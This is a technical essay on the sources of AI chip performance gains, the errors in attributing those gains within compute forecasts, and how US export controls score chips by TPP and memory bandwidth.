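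Ternary models have weights that can only be −1, 0 or 1, so the chip adds, subtracts or skips each input instead of multiplying. Each weight needs at least 1.58 bits, so a model with 70 billion parameters could take as little as 14 gigabytes, compared with 39 in NVFP4. An H100 serving one user with a short context could then generate up to 240 tokens per second instead of 85. This helps only if the model stays accurate with such coarse weights, and the gain is smaller with long contexts because the KV cache doesn't shrink.

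### Logarithmic numbers

In his 2023 talk, Dally proposed using the bits differently, in a logarithmic format that stores a number's base-two logarithm. Neighboring values then always differ by the same ratio. With two bits for the fractional part of the logarithm, that ratio is 2^(1/4), or about 1.19, and rounding is off by at most 9%. Dally put the worst error at 13% for a comparable 4-bit floating-point format and 33% for 4-bit integers.

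The chip can multiply two such numbers just by adding their logarithms. Adding the numbers themselves is harder, because the chip first has to convert them back to ordinary numbers. Dally's solution is to group products whose logarithms have the same fractional part, add up each group by shifting bits, and convert only the group totals.

By his figures, an 8-bit multiplication takes 0.2 picojoules and an 8-bit addition 0.03. A full 8-bit multiply-accumulate in a matrix unit takes about 0.37, including overhead, so replacing the multiplication with an addition would improve energy efficiency by at most 1.85x, before counting the energy used for conversion. The saving would be smaller at 4 bits, where the multiplier is already small. Logarithmic numbers therefore look more useful for making short formats accurate than for making them faster.

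### Instruction overhead

Overhead accounts for about a fifth of the energy of a 16-bit matrix instruction and a sixth of the energy of an 8-bit one, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by 1.27x and 1.19x, respectively. The possible gain is probably smaller today, because those figures describe the small instructions of 2017 and 2018.

NVIDIA is still enlarging the instructions. It says Rubin's matrix units take in twice as much data along the dimension they sum over, so a multiplication that needs four steps on Blackwell needs two on Rubin. If overhead starts at 16% of the total, doubling the arithmetic per instruction lowers it to 9%. Removing all the remaining overhead would then gain only 1.09x.

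### Sparsity

The fixed pattern of two zeros in every four values can at most double speed, and three zeros in every four could double it again. Developers have mostly ignored the feature so far because it required pruning and retraining models.

Rubin removes zeros from the intermediate results instead. In attention, the chip first computes a dense set of scores, one for every pair of tokens. It then keeps two scores in each group of four, which reduces the computation in the later steps. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports NVIDIA's claim that those steps run about twice as fast. The scoring step stays dense and doesn't speed up. If attention consists of three equally long steps and two of them take half as long, attention runs 1.5 times as fast overall. The rest of the model speeds up only if sparsity works there too.

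Operators can switch the feature on with a software setting, which removes the main obstacle. But the evidence on accuracy comes from NVIDIA and consists of benchmark charts and a pair of nearly identical images, which ServeTheHome calls "just one handpicked data point." Sparse ratings would become a fair guide to speed only if outside tests confirmed the accuracy on long agent sessions and if complete programs ran close to the sparse rating.

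### Utilization

Better utilization can speed up a training run at 40% of peak by at most 2.5x. A more realistic limit is 1.8x, because even a program that only multiplies large matrices reached just 73% of an H100's rated peak in SemiAnalysis's test.

Inference for a single user has more room to improve. If memory bandwidth were the only limit, eight B200s could generate about 1,500 tokens per second for one user of GLM-5 in FP8, but TileRT's best result was 494. The rest of the time goes mostly to delays, which new hardware does little to reduce. SemiAnalysis notes that memory bandwidth rises two- to threefold with each generation of GPUs, but the time a chip waits for a piece of data to arrive has not improved at all.

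If a developer reached every ceiling, the remaining one-time gains would multiply to 12x: 2x from 2-bit numbers, 1.2x from reducing overhead, 2x from sparsity and 2.5x from utilization. A cautious estimate is 2.8x, with no usable gain from 2-bit numbers, 1.1x from reducing overhead, 1.4x from sparsity (the ratio of Rubin's sparse and dense ratings) and 1.8x from utilization.

### Denser chips

Transistor density is further from any ceiling. Transistors per die increased eightfold from the V100 to Rubin, or 26% a year. The table splits the gains of NVIDIA's current and next chips relative to the rack version of the B300.

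| Change | Rated gain | Sources of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| B300 to Rubin, BF16 | 1.6x | 1.6x as many transistors |
| B300 to Rubin, FP8 | 3.5x | 1.6x as many transistors, 2.2x from design |
| B300 to Rubin, dense FP4 | 2.3x | 1.6x as many transistors, 1.4x from design |
| B300 to Rubin, memory bandwidth | 2.4x to 2.8x | 2x wider connection, 1.2x to 1.4x faster signals |
| Rubin to Rubin Ultra as first announced, FP4 | 2x | Twice as many dies |

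NVIDIA says that Rubin's matrix units do twice as much work per clock cycle. That doubling must be mainly in the short number formats. It can hardly apply to BF16, since the chip also has 40% more processor blocks than the complete Blackwell Ultra design. SemiAnalysis suspects a similar choice in Rubin CPX, a single-die variant, and attributes its FP4 speed to fewer high-precision circuits.

NVIDIA's next full generation, Feynman, is due in 2028. Jon Peddie Research reports that it will use A16, a 1.6-nanometer process from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. As with earlier processes, the denser chips will probably run hotter. Factory capacity is also short. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026), in *Nvidia*, write that TSMC's 3-nanometer production limits how many AI chips the industry can make.

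### More dies per package

NVIDIA first planned to put four full-size dies in one Rubin Ultra package, due in the second half of 2027, for 100 petaFLOPS in FP4. That is twice Rubin's sparse rating with twice as many dies, so the entire gain would have come from adding silicon, with no increase in speed per die.

Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, reports that NVIDIA has dropped the quad-die design because of manufacturing concerns. According to Wccftech, a large package can warp as its parts heat up, which reduces the share of finished packages that work. NVIDIA would instead mount two two-die packages side by side on a board. The board would have the same total speed as the four-die package, but a forecaster who counts each package as one GPU would see speed per GPU stay the same instead of doubling.

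*NVIDIA's Feynman AI Chip Poised to Break the CoWoS Size Barrier* (Zafar, 2026) cites an analyst who expects TSMC to start producing larger packages on glass-based panels in 2028. NVIDIA also plans to stack Feynman's GPU dies, according to *Nvidia Feynman comes with stacked GPU dies and custom HBM* (heise online). Stacking avoids the limit on package area, but the dies must then shed their heat through the same surface.

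### More power

From the V100 to Rubin, power per GPU rose by 22% to 25% a year. Another nine years at that pace would bring it to between 11,000 and 18,000 watts. Liquid cooling may make that possible, but the extra power per chip would not help a company whose data center has a fixed supply of electricity. If each chip does twice as much work by drawing twice the power, the company can run only half as many chips, and the total work they do stays the same.

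Such a company can gain by using more of its electricity supply. Operators normally leave some of it unused to cover short peaks in demand. Rubin's power supplies store energy to smooth these peaks, and NVIDIA says that this and other controls allow up to 40% more GPUs on the same electricity supply. It lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt data center, or 2,500 watts of the site's power per GPU. If the full 40% applies, the same site would otherwise support about 28,600. This gain can't recur once the unused margin is gone.

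### Faster and larger memory

Each Rubin GPU has eight 12-layer stacks of memory (Mujtaba, 2026, *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell*). The memory is HBM4, which has twice as many data lines per stack as the previous generation. Engineers can add more data lines again or send signals faster, so bandwidth can keep growing, but the memory is scarce and expensive.

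The shortage is already affecting designs. Li (2026), in *Nvidia tests leaner Rubin Ultra memory designs*, reports that NVIDIA is testing versions with much less memory. Wang (2026), in *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise*, reports a move from 12 layers per stack to eight. If the layers stay the same size, this cuts each stack's capacity by a third, but it need not reduce bandwidth, which depends on the connection to each stack.

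The loss may matter less than it seems. In the earlier example of Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB300s, a third less memory would cut the number of requests in progress from about 4,500 to 3,000. Total output would fall by only about 1%, because nearly all the data the chips read is KV caches, and they would have fewer caches to read at each step. The loss would matter more for agents, whose caches take up memory even while the agents wait for a tool to finish. With less memory, the system would have to move some of those caches elsewhere or recompute them.

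Memory on the processor is much faster. NVIDIA has licensed the designs of the chip company Groq, whose latest chip has 500 megabytes of it, so a rack of 256 holds only 128 gigabytes. Kimi K2.6's trillion 4-bit weights and their scale factors take up more than 512 gigabytes, so the model would need at least five racks for its weights alone. Patel and colleagues expect a later version of the chip, planned alongside Feynman, to have ordinary memory chips bonded directly on top, which would add capacity with only slightly lower speed.

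### Larger linked groups

NVIDIA's March 2026 roadmap raised the number of GPUs connected by fast links from 72 to 144 and 576 for Rubin Ultra, and to 1,152 for Feynman. Patel and colleagues expected the 576-GPU version to be used mainly for tests, and warned that the plans for the 1,152-GPU version would probably change. NVIDIA uses copper cables within a rack and optical links between racks. It has not managed to double the speed of each copper line again, so more bandwidth now requires more lines or more optics.

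In July, James (2026) reported in *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* that circuit-board problems had delayed the 144-GPU rack, but NVIDIA said its roadmap was intact. AMD is also moving toward large multi-GPU systems, with a 72-GPU system built from its MI455X chip.

Larger groups give diminishing returns for a model of a given size. In the earlier example with 70 gigabytes of weights, 72 H100s were about 19 times as fast as one. Doubling the group to 144 raises that only to 22 times, and no group can exceed 26 times, because the exchanges still take 0.8 milliseconds per token. Halving the time per exchange would help far more, making 144 chips 38 times as fast as one. Rubin's new method for confirming that data has arrived is meant to shorten these exchanges. Models with more weights keep gaining speed from extra chips up to larger group sizes.

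### Can Huang's law continue?

Merritt reports in *Heeding Huang's Law* that Dally expects AI chip performance to keep compounding, even as the gains from Moore's law diminish. Dally's 2023 list of future directions includes smaller and logarithmic numbers, a separate scale for each short run of values, more sparsity, better circuits, stacked memory, and programs that keep data closer to the multipliers. NVIDIA has since delivered several of these. Blackwell has 4-bit formats with block scaling, and Rubin has sparsity in intermediate results.

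Moving data offers more room for gains than arithmetic does. On Dally's slides, reading a 32-bit number takes 640 picojoules from separate memory chips, 50 from a large memory on the chip and 5 from a small memory beside the multipliers. Shifting a read from separate memory chips to the small memory, where a program can do so, cuts the energy of that read by a factor of 128.

Dally also described a 5-nanometer test chip that does 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, about five times Rubin's dense FP4 rating at 1,800 watts. But the test chip reaches that figure at its lowest voltage, with half of the inputs set to zero. If it runs at its lowest clock speed at that voltage, two full-size dies of such circuits would do about 3,300 trillion operations per second, less than a tenth of Rubin's speed. Much of the extra efficiency therefore requires more silicon.

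Designers can also shape hardware to the workload, which is another reason for optimism. NVIDIA has Rubin GPUs handle attention and gives much of the remaining work to Groq's chips, which have faster memory. It projects up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt from the combination for trillion-parameter models. But SemiAnalysis points out that buyers of specialized chips fix their mix of chips when they order, whereas GPUs can switch between tasks within hours.

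AI could speed up the engineering too. According to SemiAnalysis, coding agents already help tune GPU programs that follow known patterns, but new approaches still need experts. Similar help with circuit design could get more arithmetic out of each transistor. Faster engineering would bring chips to the ceilings sooner, but it wouldn't raise the limit on utilization or make memory cheaper.

The skeptics' argument is mainly about number formats. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider it "implausible" that bit widths can keep shrinking as they did in NVIDIA's chart of Huang's law. Going from 16 bits to 4 took two halvings, and two more would leave a single bit, so the skeptics are right about the long run.

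Since the V100, 16-bit peaks have grown 48% a year. To double AI performance every year, as NVIDIA's version of the law requires, other improvements would have to contribute another 1.35x a year. The remaining one-time gains could supply that for about eight years if developers reached every ceiling, but for only three to four years on the cautious estimate. The 48% is not guaranteed either. With no more dies per package and no further gain per transistor, growth would fall to 26% a year, the past rate from density alone. At constant power, the past gains amount to only 17% to 20% a year.

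The table summarizes the room left for each factor. Past contributions run from the V100 to Rubin unless the table gives another comparison.

| Factor | Past contribution | Remaining room | Main constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | FP4 is 8.75x as fast as BF16 on Rubin | 2x from 4 bits to 2, less in use | Accuracy |
| Larger matrix instructions | 14x less energy per 16-bit operation than single instructions | 1.1x to 1.3x | Little overhead left |
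| Sparsity | 2x in ratings since 2020, rarely used | 1.4x to 2x | Accuracy and software |
| Utilization in training | From 21% for GPT-3 to between 35% and 50% | 1.8x to 2.5x from a level of 40% | Clock speed under load, waiting for data |
| Transistors per die | 8x | No near limit; 26% a year so far | Heat, factory cost and capacity |
| Dies per package | 2x | 2x or more with larger or stacked packages | Warping and heat |
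| Power per chip | 6x to 7.7x | No near limit per chip, but no gain where total power is fixed | Electricity and cooling |
| Memory bandwidth | 21x | No near limit; 2x to 3x per generation so far | Supply and price of memory |
| Linked groups of chips | From 8 GPUs to 72 | 16x as many GPUs on the 2028 roadmap | Speed and delay of links |

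## How have attribution errors distorted compute forecasts?

A forecaster who credits a gain to the wrong factor may extend a trend that has ended or miss one that is continuing. The documented errors range from a few percent to about twentyfold. The largest came from tracking a kind of arithmetic that AI developers had mostly stopped using.

### Following the wrong format

Epoch AI's 2022 study of 470 GPUs also found that FP32 speed per dollar grew 32% a year, doubling about every 2.5 years. For the GPUs that AI researchers typically used, it grew 40% a year, doubling every 2.07 years. Both rates were far below Huang's law.

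One author later wrote that the result was accurate in a narrow sense but may have misled people. The researchers knew at the time that FP32 speed leaves out matrix units and shorter number formats. The result had persuaded this author that computing power was growing more slowly than people thought and that most progress came from higher spending. The author still thinks spending contributed most, but now believes usable computing power has probably grown faster than Moore's law.

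Comparing the P100 of 2016 with the B200 shows how large the error can get. The B200 is about 6 times as fast in FP32. Epoch AI puts the price of a GB300 at 5.5 times the P100's launch price after inflation, and based on its price ranges, a GB200, the rack version of the B200, costs about 14% less than that. Performance per dollar therefore rose by only about a quarter in eight years when measured in FP32, but about 25-fold when measured by Total Processing Performance (TPP).

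Because TPP cancels the usual gain from shorter number formats, nearly all of the twentyfold difference comes from matrix units. An analyst who corrected the FP32 figures only for shorter formats would still miss that difference.

### What longer forecasts assumed about hardware

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast called "biological anchors". She estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using comparisons such as the computation done by a human brain, and then asked when someone could afford it. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* says she assumed that the price of computation would halve roughly every 2.5 years, and calls this too optimistic. In 2022, Epoch AI found the same rate for FP32.

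In 2023, Tom Davidson extended the model to include AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median date for human-level AI from 2053 to 2043. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws on work by John Crox to compare both forecasts with what happened. Cotra and Davidson were close on hardware prices and spending. Their big error was in algorithmic progress, which they estimated at 30% a year when it was about 200%.

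Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, grew 10.7x a year instead of the 3.6x that the two forecasters expected. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of the gap. The rest is close to the growth in the length of training runs, which both forecasters left out and Epoch AI puts at 1.4x a year. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, the forecast date moved to 2030.

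To see roughly how much the hardware rate matters in such a model, suppose effective compute must grow at a constant yearly rate by twelve orders of magnitude, the span mentioned in the review.

| Assumptions | Growth in effective compute per year | Years needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra and Davidson's total, with hardware at 32% a year | 3.6x | 21.6 |
| Hardware at 49% a year, Epoch AI's current rate per dollar | 4.1x | 19.7 |
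| Hardware at 138% a year, from NVIDIA's chart of Huang's law | 6.5x | 14.8 |
| Hardware at 32%, algorithms at 200% instead of 30% | 8.3x | 13.1 |

Updating the hardware rate brings the date forward by two years. Mistaking Huang's law for a price trend would bring it forward by almost seven years, nearly as much as correcting the assumption about algorithms does. Cotra entered hardware progress as a single value, so uncertainty about it could not widen her range of dates. The comment on her draft also raises this objection.

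Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, made a shorter-range estimate for AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. Dean expected the world's AI computing power to grow 2.25x a year through 2027, with 1.35x from more efficient chips and 1.65x from making more of them. The 1.35x is Epoch AI's historical trend, apparently for FP32 speed per chip, but Dean applied it to 16-bit speed per unit of silicon, which is a different quantity because chips have also grown larger.

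Dean checked the figure against NVIDIA's plans. Under those plans, Rubin would be 6 times as fast as the H100 at 16 bits and have 2.4 times as much silicon, a gain of 2.5x per unit of silicon in three years, or 1.35x a year. The Rubin that NVIDIA released is 4 times as fast in BF16 and has about twice the silicon, so the gain per unit of silicon was about 2x. But Dean counted chips by TPP, and in FP8 Rubin's TPP is almost 9 times the H100's. The forecast of a 6x gain was therefore 1.5x too high in BF16 and 1.5x too low in TPP.

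Dean still came close on the total, forecasting chips equivalent to 18 million H100s by the end of 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of about 20 million. Dean's starting point was higher than Epoch AI's and the growth rate was lower, so the two differences nearly canceled out. Dean had the total slightly more than doubling during 2025, from 8.5 million, whereas Epoch AI finds that it tripled, which implies a starting point below 7 million.

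### Extending one-time gains

Epoch AI estimates that chips' 16-bit speed grows 36% a year, while Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate 62%. A third rate, 138%, comes from NVIDIA's chart of Huang's law. Over four years, these rates would multiply a chip's speed by 3.4, 6.9 and 32, respectively. Rubin, which came out two years after the B200, allows an early test of all three.

| Yearly growth | B200, 2024 | Forecast for 2026 | Rubin, 2026 | Forecast ÷ actual |
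|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% | 2,250 (BF16) | 4,160 | 4,000 | 1.04 |
| 62% | 2,250 (BF16) | 5,900 | 4,000 | 1.5 |
| 138% | 20,000 (sparse FP4) | 113,000 | 50,000 | 2.3 |

The two higher rates include one-time gains, such as those from adding matrix units, and Rubin repeated none of them. If chips keep improving only as fast as they did from the B200 to Rubin, the forecasts for 2028 will be too high by factors of 2.2 and 5.

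The 36% annual growth rate succeeded partly by luck, since it was checked against only one chip and Epoch AI's series mostly follows ordinary cores. In FP8, the same rate would have predicted 8,300 TFLOP/s for Rubin, less than half of the actual 17,500. NVIDIA put much of Rubin's silicon into short number formats, and a forecaster who allows for no new one-time gains will miss jumps like that.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

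Forecasters who add up different chips need a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses the H100-equivalent:

> H100-equivalents = number of chips × (chip's peak dense 8-bit speed ÷ H100's peak dense 8-bit speed)

Google's TPU v7 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI counts a million of them as about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because developers now widely use 8-bit formats to run models, and the major laboratories also train in them. It calls the measure an imperfect proxy because chips can perform differently in practice than on paper.

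The table gives the value of one chip under four conversions. The third compares each chip in its shortest format with the H100 in FP8. The MI300X's specifications come from *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, an online reference page.

| Chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Speed in shortest format | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
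| MI300X | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| GB200 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 2.4 |
| GB300 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.6 | 2.4 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 17.7 | 5.7 |

Three of the four conversions give nearly the same world total for the end of 2025. Epoch AI's 8-bit figure is about 20 million H100 equivalents. Dividing the world's total memory bandwidth, about 70 million terabytes per second, by that of one H100 gives 21 million. A 16-bit conversion would hardly change the total, because most chips are twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

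Google's older TPU v4 is an exception because it runs no faster with 8-bit numbers. In Epoch AI's sales data, about 263,000 of these chips count as 36,000 H100s. Converting by 16-bit speed instead would give 73,000, but the difference is far too small to affect the world total.

Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA had sold 1.9 million GB200s and 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025. Rating those chips in FP4 and leaving the others at 8 bits raises the world total of AI compute from 20 million to about 32 million H100 equivalents.

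The conversion matters more for a single country or company, whose chips may differ from the average. NVIDIA sold about 963,000 H20s in 2024, according to Epoch AI. They count as 144,000 H100s by arithmetic speed but as 1.15 million by memory bandwidth, eight times as many. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, from the think tank IFP, estimates that without exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. The range depends on whether Blackwell chips are rated in FP8 or FP4.

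Poor documentation also makes some chips' performance hard to estimate. Epoch AI counts the Siyuan 590, made by the Chinese company Cambricon, as 0.26 of an H100, based on a press report of its 8-bit speed. Using a reported 16-bit speed instead would give 0.35, and using a total processing performance (TPP) figure from bank analysts would give 0.28.

Growth rates also depend on the unit. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling every nine months since 2024, or growing about 2.5x a year. This was down from roughly 6x in 2023, when the H100 first sold in large numbers. Epoch AI also sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. NVIDIA had recorded no sales of Rubin by the end of July.

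The choice of conversion will matter more once Rubin sales enter the data. If NVIDIA went from selling only GB300s to selling the same number of chips, half of them Rubins, the computing power it adds per quarter would rise 2.25x measured by 8-bit speed, 1.7x by memory bandwidth and 1.3x by 16-bit speed. Someone who follows only the 8-bit series could mistake this for a surge in production.

### Multiplying chip-hours by the wrong peak

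Analysts often estimate a training run's compute by multiplying its chip-hours by the chip's peak throughput and an assumed utilization. DeepSeek-V3 is a good test case because its parameter and token counts give the correct total, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The estimates below all use the run's 2.66 million chip-hours.

| Peak used (trillions per second) | Utilization used | Estimate | Estimate ÷ correct figure |
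|---|---|---|---|
| 989 (BF16) | 35% | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.0 |
| 989 (BF16) | 40% | 3.8 × 10^24 | 1.15 |
| 1,979 (FP8) | 40% | 7.6 × 10^24 | 2.3 |
| 989 (BF16) | 17% | 1.6 × 10^24 | 0.5 |

Utilization of 40% is typical only when measured against the 16-bit peak. In the third row, an analyst who correctly reads that DeepSeek trained in FP8 can easily apply that 40% to the FP8 peak instead. Using the wrong peak doubles the estimate, and the 40% figure, which is slightly too high, adds another 15%. In the last row, the analyst multiplies the BF16 peak by a utilization measured against the FP8 peak, which halves the estimate.

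Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. At that rate, a twofold error equals about five months of growth, which is modest in a long forecast but large when comparing two rival laboratories.

Forecasters can make the same mistake with H100-equivalents, even if they never choose a peak themselves. Dean assumed 40% utilization when converting computing power into training operations. If a forecaster counts a Rubin as 8.8 H100s and assumes each H100 delivers 40% of its 16-bit peak, the Rubin appears to deliver 3,500 trillion operations per second. A BF16 training run at 40% utilization would get 1,600 trillion. The two methods agree for a GB300, because it counts as 2.5 H100s at both 8 and 16 bits.

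### Counting one gain twice

Shorter number formats need both new circuits and software that can use them, so a forecaster can count the resulting gain as either hardware progress or algorithmic progress. A forecast that multiplies the growth rates for hardware and algorithms counts this gain twice if both rates include it.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT estimated how fast algorithms have made inference cheaper. They grouped open models by MMLU-Pro score and compared the prices of older and newer models with similar scores. For each model they used the cheapest provider's current price, so old and new models both ran on current hardware. They concluded that efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 10 each year.

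The study counts quantization, which means rounding a model's numbers to fewer bits, as algorithmic progress. That is reasonable in a study that holds hardware fixed, but multiplying the result by a hardware trend that already includes FP4 counts some of the gain from lower precision twice.

The switch from FP8 to FP4 accounts for 3x of the GB300's 7.6x lead over the H100. If the estimate of algorithmic progress also includes the full saving from that switch, the forecast counts it twice and is 3x too high. Spread over the three years between the two chips, the error inflates forecast growth by 1.44x a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is a third of the low estimate of algorithmic progress and a sixth of the high one.

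The overlap is probably smaller. When memory bandwidth limits inference, as it often does, 4-bit weights speed it up by at most 1.8x. Any savings from quantization would also show up in the cost per parameter, which Gundlach and colleagues found had fallen relatively little for high-quality models. Forecasters can avoid double counting by using a hardware trend for a fixed number format or by removing quantization from the algorithmic estimate.

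Estimates of algorithmic progress in training usually count the operations needed to reach a given quality, so they include the extra operations that 4-bit training needs. These show up as a small loss in algorithmic efficiency, which offsets part of the rise in the chip's rating.

Prices can also reflect market effects. Epoch AI finds that the price of a fixed level of performance has fallen 9x to 900x a year, depending on the level. Gundlach and colleagues think much of the most dramatic decline comes from causes other than technical progress, such as growing competition. Shrinking profit margins can lower prices only until sellers charge what the service costs them, so a forecaster who treats the whole decline as technical progress is projecting another one-time gain into the future.

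### Errors beside growth in spending

One defense of compute forecasts is that these errors are small compared with the growth in the number of chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 large AI computing systems from 2019 to 2025. Among systems that ranked in the world's top ten when they started operating, 16-bit performance grew 2.5x a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6x a year.

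The leading systems at the start and end of the period show the same even split between chip count and speed per chip. Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, had 27,648 V100s in 2019. Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, had 200,000 H100s and H200s in March 2025. Colossus has 7.2 times as many chips, each 7.9 times as fast, so it is 57 times as powerful. Rating Colossus in FP8 and Summit at 16 bits would double the ratio to 114.

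Pilz and colleagues compare their figure of 1.6x annual growth in performance per chip with 1.38x for 16-bit speed across AI chips in general. They think the gap arises because the largest systems use leading chips rather than average ones. A forecaster who used the general rate from 2019 would be too low by a factor of 2.4 after six years. Total performance grows about 240-fold in that time at 2.5x a year, so the forecast would still be roughly right about the scale.

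Technology and money did not contribute equally despite the even split, because newer chips also cost more. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of leading systems grew 1.9x a year, which leaves only about 1.3x a year for performance per dollar. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for 70% of the growth, so the author who regretted the FP32 study was right that most of it came from spending.

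According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's data centers grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts two years later, while its computing power rose from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. On a logarithmic scale, about 80% of the increase in computing power came from using more electricity, and the other 20% came from more computing power per watt.

The defense holds only as long as spending and chip production keep growing this fast. Dean expected limits on the supply of silicon wafers to slow the growth in chip production from 1.65x a year to about 1.25x after 2027. At that slower rate, production would grow only threefold over five years. Over the same five years, efficiency per unit of silicon would grow 3.2x at the rate Rubin achieved in BF16 over Dean's three-year period, but 12x at the rate it achieved in TPP. The choice between BF16 and TPP would therefore change the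 forecast by a larger factor than five years of production growth would.

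## Have export controls limited the right kind of performance?

The United States has restricted sales of AI chips to China since October 2022. The limits have mostly covered arithmetic speed, making large models more expensive to train there. Until April 2025 they did not cover memory bandwidth, so NVIDIA could sell China a chip that generated answers for a single user faster than an H100. The government then added a bandwidth limit for direct sales, but its newest rule, from November 2026, is again based only on arithmetic speed.

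### How the rules score a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes the chip rules. Its main measure is TPP, which it introduced in the Federal Register (2023) that October. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, TPP replaced a similar measure called "bits x TOPS" and came with clearer criteria for calculating it. The formula is:

> TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × bit width

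This is the chip's dense peak throughput times the bit width. If a chip scores differently in different formats, the highest score applies. BIS also uses a measure of how tightly a designer has packed that performance:

> performance density = TPP ÷ area of the processor dies in square millimeters

The table gives the TPP of several NVIDIA chips in each format.

| Chip | TPP at 16 bits | TPP at 8 bits | TPP at 4 bits | Score under the rules |
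|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 4,992 | – | 4,992 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2,368 | – | 2,368 |
| H100 and H200 | 15,824 | 15,832 | – | 15,832 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 54,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

TPP is neutral between formats only when halving the bits doubles the speed. The B300 is no faster than the B200 at 8 or 16 bits, but its extra FP4 speed raises its TPP 50% above the B200's. Rubin's speed more than doubles from 16 to 8 bits, so its TPP is 8.8 times the H200's although it is only 4 times as fast in BF16.

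The same TPP limit can therefore allow very different 16-bit speeds. At a limit of 21,000, a chip with the H200's proportions of speed across formats could do about 1,310 trillion BF16 operations per second, while one with Rubin's could do only 600 trillion. A designer who wanted more 16-bit speed under the limit could leave out the extra circuits for short formats.

### Chips redesigned to fit the rules

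The first rule, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), took effect on October 21, 2022. It restricted only chips that both scored at least 4,800 on a measure calculated much like TPP and could move data to and from other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that the data-speed limit excluded traffic to memory chips and that the rule applied only to China.

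The A100 scored 4,992 and had links of exactly 600 gigabytes per second, so NVIDIA only had to slow down the links to sell it in China. The A800, the slowed version, had links of 400 gigabytes per second, and so did the H800, a version of the H100. The table shows how much of the original chip's performance each version for China kept.

| Version for China | Original | Arithmetic speed | Link speed | Memory bandwidth |
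|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | A100 | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| H800 (2023) | H100 | 100% | 44% | 100% |
| H20 (2024) | H100 | 15% | 100% | 119% |

Slower links between chips seem to have hindered developers only slightly. DeepSeek's H800s did roughly 10% less arithmetic per second when training V3 than Meta's H100s did when training Llama 3, although the models are too different for a close comparison.

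In October 2023, BIS dropped its limit on the speed of links between chips and restricted chips by arithmetic performance alone. It added a limit on performance density because buyers could otherwise have combined many small chips, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard explains in *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule*. A chip with the H100's density and a TPP just under 4,800 would need 247 square millimeters of silicon, and three or four of them would match an H100.

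The thresholds, which Export Compliance Daily lists, restrict a data center chip if it meets any of these conditions:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a density of 1.6 or more
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density of 3.2 or more

A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 falls into the stricter of two categories if its density is at least 5.92. Even the L4, a small card with a TPP of about 1,920, meets both conditions, because its die measures only 294 square millimeters, which gives it a density of 6.5.

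The H20 fits just below these limits. Its TPP of 2,368 is 1.3% under the 2,400 threshold. NVIDIA built it on the H100's 814-square-millimeter die with many of the circuits switched off, which gives a density of 2.9. The density rule favored this design, because the same TPP on any die smaller than 740 square millimeters would have required a license.

### Limits on memory

BIS extended its controls to memory in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*, published on December 5, 2024. The rule restricts stacks of high-bandwidth memory that move more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. This made it harder for Chinese companies to buy memory for their own AI chips. The rule did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so NVIDIA could still sell the H20, which has 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth.

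In April 2025, the government told NVIDIA that the H20 needed a license too. NVIDIA disclosed that the requirement also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. This was the first time a processor's memory bandwidth could trigger a license requirement. Three months later the administration said sales could resume, Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Chinese regulators then banned H20 imports, according to IFP, apparently to promote domestic chips.

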